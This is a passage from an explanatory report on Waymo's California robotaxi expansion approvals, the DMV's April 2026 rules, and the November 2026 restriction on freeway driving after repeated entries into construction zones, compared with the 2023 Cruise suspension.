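Nobody protested the second expansion. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025) lists 23 letters of support, including one from San José's mayor, Matt Mahan. Local supporters said the service would be useful during the 2026 Super Bowl and World Cup.

Waymo's revised plan had more detail on the staff who help its cars remotely and on the street. It also described a way for the car to play messages to people outside, including anyone vandalising it.

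Staff took 54 days to approve this uncontested application, 12 days longer than they had taken over the contested one in 2024.

### Why the third approval took 266 days

The third enlargement was much larger, covering the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, according to Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026). It involved 18 counties, 12 in the north and six in the south, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Waymo获批扩大自动驾驶出租车服务 涉及加州18个县* (2026). Waymo also asked to carry paying passengers in the Ojai, a new electric car formerly called the Zeekr, alongside its Jaguar I-Paces.

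Waymo accounted for 68 of the 266 days by waiting that long after the DMV's approval to file with the CPUC. The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 happened during that wait, but the CPUC does not link it to the timing of Waymo's filing in its account of the case.

The CPUC's 198 days divide into three periods:

- **28 January to 1 May, 93 days:** staff received the protests and Waymo's reply, and reviewed the plan.
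- **1 to 15 May, 14 days:** Waymo answered questions from staff.
- **15 May to 14 August, 91 days:** staff allowed a second, shorter protest period, which ended on 28 May, and completed their review.

The protests from San Diego's transit operator and its taxicab advisory committee probably explain little of the delay. In 2024, staff had dealt with five protests within 42 days. Waymo replied to the San Diego protests on 24 February, but staff did not send their questions for another 66 days.

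The transit operator had cited the December power cut when it raised its concern about stalled cars. CPUC staff left that concern to the DMV, but they also asked Waymo how it protects riders during "operational disruptions", such as power cuts, according to 凤凰网. The DMV had approved the new territory a month before the outage, so the CPUC's review was the first to follow it.

In its January filing, Waymo had already described a team that prepares for such events through exercises and learns from real ones. It also said it was looking for ways to coordinate more closely with local emergency managers. In May it gave staff more information about its response teams, the changes it makes to operations during a major disruption, and its messages to riders.

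Staff also asked about children travelling alone. Waymo requires account holders in California to be at least 18, but an adult could order a car for a child. Waymo described how it detects and responds to unaccompanied minors in its cars and enforces its terms of service. Staff accepted both sets of answers as responsive to their request.

These questions cannot explain the whole delay. Staff spent 93 days on the application before asking them, longer than either of the earlier reviews took in total, and Waymo answered in two weeks. The size of the new territory and the addition of a new vehicle may have slowed the review, but the CPUC's approval letter gives no reason for the delay.

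The review also ran past its first deadline. General Order 96-B allows 150 days for a Tier 2 letter, and in February the CPUC had put the application on hold until 27 June, the 150th day. 凤凰网 gives a later date, 25 September, which suggests that the CPUC extended the hold.

### Did the state ignore local governments?

San Mateo County accused the CPUC in 2024 of operating "on autopilot" and refusing to consider troubling evidence. The usual answer to such complaints is that cities and counties have no veto. Waymo (2026) made the same argument against the San Diego protests, pointing out that the CPUC had rejected local control in the Deployment Decision.

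The CPUC answered the objections in a staff letter, a resolution and a rehearing order. Local governments were divided, and San José's mayor was among the supporters.

San Mateo County's application asked for a hearing, further safety measures and an environmental review, not a veto, so the lack of a veto does not answer its complaint. The CPUC referred questions about driving to the DMV and questions about policy to its own rulemaking. The DMV's rules gave cities no hearing on an approval. A county could send evidence of blocked roads to either agency, but neither had to hold a hearing on it before Waymo expanded. The county was largely right that the CPUC had declined to weigh its evidence on road safety.

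Local governments also lack a veto partly because the CPUC declined in 2020 to require local consent for paid service. It can reconsider that decision in the rulemaking to which staff referred San Diego's objections.

Canepa also complained in 2024 that San Mateo County officials had "not heard a peep from Waymo" about its plans (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024). Waymo had told the CPUC that it was in contact with city officials in Los Angeles and on the Peninsula. Both statements could be true, since Canepa was speaking for the county.

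Canepa supported Senate Bill 915, which would have let local governments pass their own rules for robotaxis, because he thought it would force Waymo to negotiate. Legislators shelved the bill in 2024.

### Where passengers could pay for a ride

By January 2026 Waymo was running its paid driverless service on the San Francisco Peninsula, including San Francisco, and in greater Los Angeles. Waymo reported millions of rides a quarter across the two regions.

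The August 2026 approval let Waymo charge fares throughout the new territory at once, but the company planned to expand gradually, starting with San Diego. CBS News' *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (2026) reported that service had not yet started in either city. A week after the approval, Aere's *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (2026) reported that the company was ready to open fully in San Diego. These reports do not establish whether paid rides had begun in either city by December 2026.

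## Freeway driving and the restriction of November 2026

### Seven years from permission to public rides

Waymo's first driverless testing permit, issued in October 2018, covered freeways, but the public could not ride on freeways in a driverless Waymo until November 2025.

For much of that time Waymo lacked other approvals. It could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023, or in Los Angeles until March 2024. But its deployment permit had allowed roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour since 2021, so the delay after those dates, about 27 months in San Francisco and 20 in Los Angeles, seems to have been Waymo's own choice. The DMV enlarged Waymo's territory on 21 November 2025, but *Waymo robotaxis take to the freeway for the first time* (James, 2025) had reported the start of freeway service four days earlier.

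A Waymo spokesperson said the company's cars had driven on California highways for years before the public rides began (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo usually starts with trials on a closed course and then tests on public roads in phases. On freeways, it carried its employees before it admitted customers.

Waymo had reason to be cautious. Its 2021 plans had allowed for a safety driver to take over on freeway ramps and in construction zones, but a driverless car has to handle both by itself.

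The freeway service opened in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Waymo was the first company in the United States to offer the public fully driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Customers had to select a "freeway" preference in the app, which then decided whether to use a freeway for each trip, as *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* explains. Waymo later added Miami and Austin. By November 2026 it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Other reports put the total at 15.

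### Why freeways are harder

At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 95 feet every second. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs nearly seven times as much road to brake from 65 miles per hour as from 25. It therefore has to recognise a closed lane from much further away.

Stopping is also less safe on a freeway than on a city street. A car that stops because it cannot interpret a situation may block a bus in the city, but on a freeway it may be in the path of traffic moving at full speed.

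Construction makes this worse because crews can open and close lanes from one night to the next, so a car cannot rely on a stored map. The car has to work out where traffic should go from cones, signs and parked trucks, and if it gets this wrong, it may drive toward people on foot.

In spring 2026 Waymo recalled its driving software over a separate fault involving floods. The federal regulator NHTSA found that on higher-speed roads a Waymo car might slow down for standing water but fail to stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. On 20 April an empty car had detected a potentially impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road and had driven on at reduced speed.

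### The DMV's rules of April 2026

The California DMV adopted its new regulations on 28 April 2026, five months after the freeway service began. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the coming months.

A company must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for a deployment permit. For cars, it must complete at least 50,000 test miles at each stage. This minimum would hardly have delayed Waymo, which had driven more than a million driverless test miles in California by November 2023. It would probably have stopped Cruise from getting its driverless deployment permit in September 2021, since Cruise reported only 6,365 driverless test miles in the state that year.

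The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV asks for a comprehensive description of the case but not all the evidence behind it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that this evidence can be highly technical and voluminous. No single safety standard exists for automated driving, so the DMV asks each company to state which standards and methods it used and how its evidence supports its case. The DMV still depends heavily on the company's own account, but it can now request specific information about incidents on public roads.

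Companies must report system failures, hard braking and immobilised driverless cars. The DMV dropped the old disengagement reports because they included routine and precautionary interventions and revealed little about safety. Waymo had criticised the reports in 2020.

Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue notices of noncompliance for moving violations by driverless cars. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official's electronic instruction.

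The rules also allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when public safety requires it. The DMV now has explicit power to order a fleet cut like the one it asked Cruise to make in August 2023.

### The construction-zone incursions of spring 2026

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones several times. Seven cars did so in the Bay Area on 18 May.

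Waymo stopped its freeway rides a few days later. On 22 May, SFist (2026) warned readers that they could not take a Waymo to San Francisco International Airport by freeway. The pause covered Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, and Waymo attributed it to the cars' performance in construction zones. A day earlier, it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

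On 17 June Waymo filed a recall report with the federal government covering 3,871 driving systems, because its cars could drive into freeway sections closed for construction. The report described more than a dozen cases of this, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. In the United States, a software recall is a formal record of a safety defect and its remedy, and a company can often fix the defect with a software update.

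This was the sixth recall of Waymo's driving system, according to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The earlier ones concerned flooded roads, stopped school buses, towed vehicles, and low-speed collisions with objects such as chains, gates and utility poles. The sixth shows that Waymo knew by June that the problem was not limited to one day in the Bay Area. A recall does not by itself show that a company is careless, since the company may have found and reported the fault itself.

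Waymo said that it had made software updates and other improvements, and it returned to freeways in late July after a pause of about ten weeks. Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

### Two incidents in November

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing.

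The second incident happened on Interstate 280 during a "traffic break", in which Highway Patrol officers slow and hold traffic behind their patrol cars while a crew clears a hazard, in this case debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video of the incident. A driverless Waymo came up to the line of stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, and hesitated. One patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo then moved back into the stopped lane.

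The Highway Patrol said that several officers had moved their cars to block the Waymo and that the agency had not been in contact with the company before or after the incident. Potter found no report of a citation, although officers had been able to issue notices of noncompliance since July.

Reports disagree about the date of the traffic break. Potter dates it to Friday 6 November, while Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dates it to Tuesday 10 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both incidents in the previous week, which fits Maxwell's date better but conflicts with the 5 November date for the Burlingame closure. The DMV acted five days after the traffic break if Potter is right, or the next day if Maxwell is.

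Waymo seems to have kept its cars on California freeways after the Burlingame incident, since one was on Interstate 280 at least a day later.

### The restriction of 11 November

On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, barring the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in California. The order took effect that day and became public on 17 November.

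The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". It based this finding on "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people and equipment were working. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the traffic break had also contributed to the decision.

Waymo can still carry paying passengers without a driver on surface streets. It can also test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, because the DMV did not restrict its permit for testing with a driver. The main effect on passengers is that some trips take longer. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) cites the example of riders in the Los Angeles area, where Waymo had by then expanded to Long Beach, Santa Clarita, Anaheim and Irvine.

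To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action. It has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to:

- construction zones;
- emergency vehicles;
- other situations on the road within their operational design domain.

These conditions are broader than the finding, which concerned only construction zones. Better cone recognition would not be enough if the cars still tried to pass patrol cars. The announced conditions specify no mileage or maximum error rate, so the DMV will have to judge when the evidence is good enough, and the restriction will stay if it finds that problems remain.

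The DMV has given no timetable. As of early December 2026, the restriction appears to be still in force.

### Which power the DMV used

The DMV most likely used its new power to impose targeted restrictions. The April rules allow it to limit where a company operates, and a freeway ban is such a limit. According to the legal commentary site Inside Global Tech, the rules also include the phrase "imminent hazard" among the grounds for revoking a permit, in section 227.48 on testing and section 228.24 on deployment. The order applied to one testing permit and one deployment permit.

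This is an inference from the wording, because press reports of the order do not name the section the DMV relied on. Inside Global Tech discusses the two sections as grounds for revocation, a much harsher step than the DMV took.

### Whose were the "prior restrictions"?

Groveman told KQED that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the incidents of 18 May. He did not say who had imposed the restrictions.

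He may have meant Waymo's own pause. Waymo announced it as the company's decision, and the press reported no DMV order in May. But the DMV could also have set conditions without announcing them, since it did not announce even the November order for six days. The DMV had gained its new power to restrict operations three weeks before the 18 May incidents.

The November order should be read differently depending on who imposed the May restrictions. If the DMV did, Waymo failed under conditions the regulator had set. If Waymo restricted itself, the DMV had let the company decide when to return to the freeways and stepped in only when the problem came back.

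### Waymo's response

Waymo said it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving. It also stopped its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin to evaluate the cars' performance, although the California DMV has no authority in those cities. Its service on surface streets continued, with more than half a million trips a week across all its markets.

Waymo had a practical reason to stop everywhere, because if the fault lies in the driving software, it may affect cars in Arizona as well as in California. The shared software also makes it more worrying that three cars entered the same closure, since cars running the same software are more likely than human drivers to repeat each other's mistakes, such as misreading a row of cones.

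Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That is hard to accept, because the recall report described more than a dozen incursions and three cars made another after Waymo said it had improved its software. The November closure may have exposed a different fault from the one Waymo had tried to fix, but the improvements had still not made the cars reliable around freeway construction.

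Waymo has also cited its general safety record in earlier disputes. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human-driven vehicles. These figures are relevant to the safety of its service as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about freeways, where Waymo had offered public rides for only about a year, with a ten-week break. They are weaker still as evidence about the safety of road crews, because only a small share of freeway driving passes through construction zones.

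### How the restriction differs from Cruise's suspension

The DMV's 2026 action against Waymo affected the same two kinds of permit as its 2023 action against Cruise, but was much less severe.

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DMV action | Suspended the deployment and driverless testing permits | Restricted the deployment and driverless testing permits |
| Roads affected | All public roads in California | All freeways in California |
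| Trigger | A crash after which the car moved about 20 feet with a pedestrian underneath | Repeated entry into construction zones, and an attempt to pass a traffic break |
| People hurt | One pedestrian | None reported |
| Finding that the company misled the DMV | Yes | None announced |
| Time from incident to order | 22 days | 6 days, if the Burlingame incident was on 5 November |
| Driving still allowed | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless service on surface streets; testing with a safety driver, including on freeways |
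| End date | None | None |

The DMV has not accused Waymo of hiding anything, whereas Cruise's conduct towards the regulator was a large part of the case against Cruise. Waymo stopped its own freeway service in May and filed a recall the following month. But it returned to the freeways with cars that still entered construction zones, and in November the DMV had to order it off California's freeways.

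The faults also differed in where they could do harm. A Cruise car might have moved off with a person underneath on any street, so limiting Cruise to certain roads would not have removed the danger. The incursions for which the DMV restricted Waymo happened on freeways. City streets have construction zones too, and the DMV did not explain in its announcement why it considered Waymo's cars safe enough around those. The obvious reason is that lower speeds give a car more time to stop and make a collision less severe.

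It is difficult to say how much Waymo benefited from being more open than Cruise. Nobody was hurt, the problem appeared on one type of road, and the DMV had a new power designed for limited measures. Any of these could have led to a milder order even if Waymo had been less open.

The restriction also left Waymo's DMV deployment permit in force, so the company could keep charging passengers in California as long as its cars stayed off the freeways. Suspending the permit would have stopped the paid service throughout the state, because a company needs one to charge for driverless rides.
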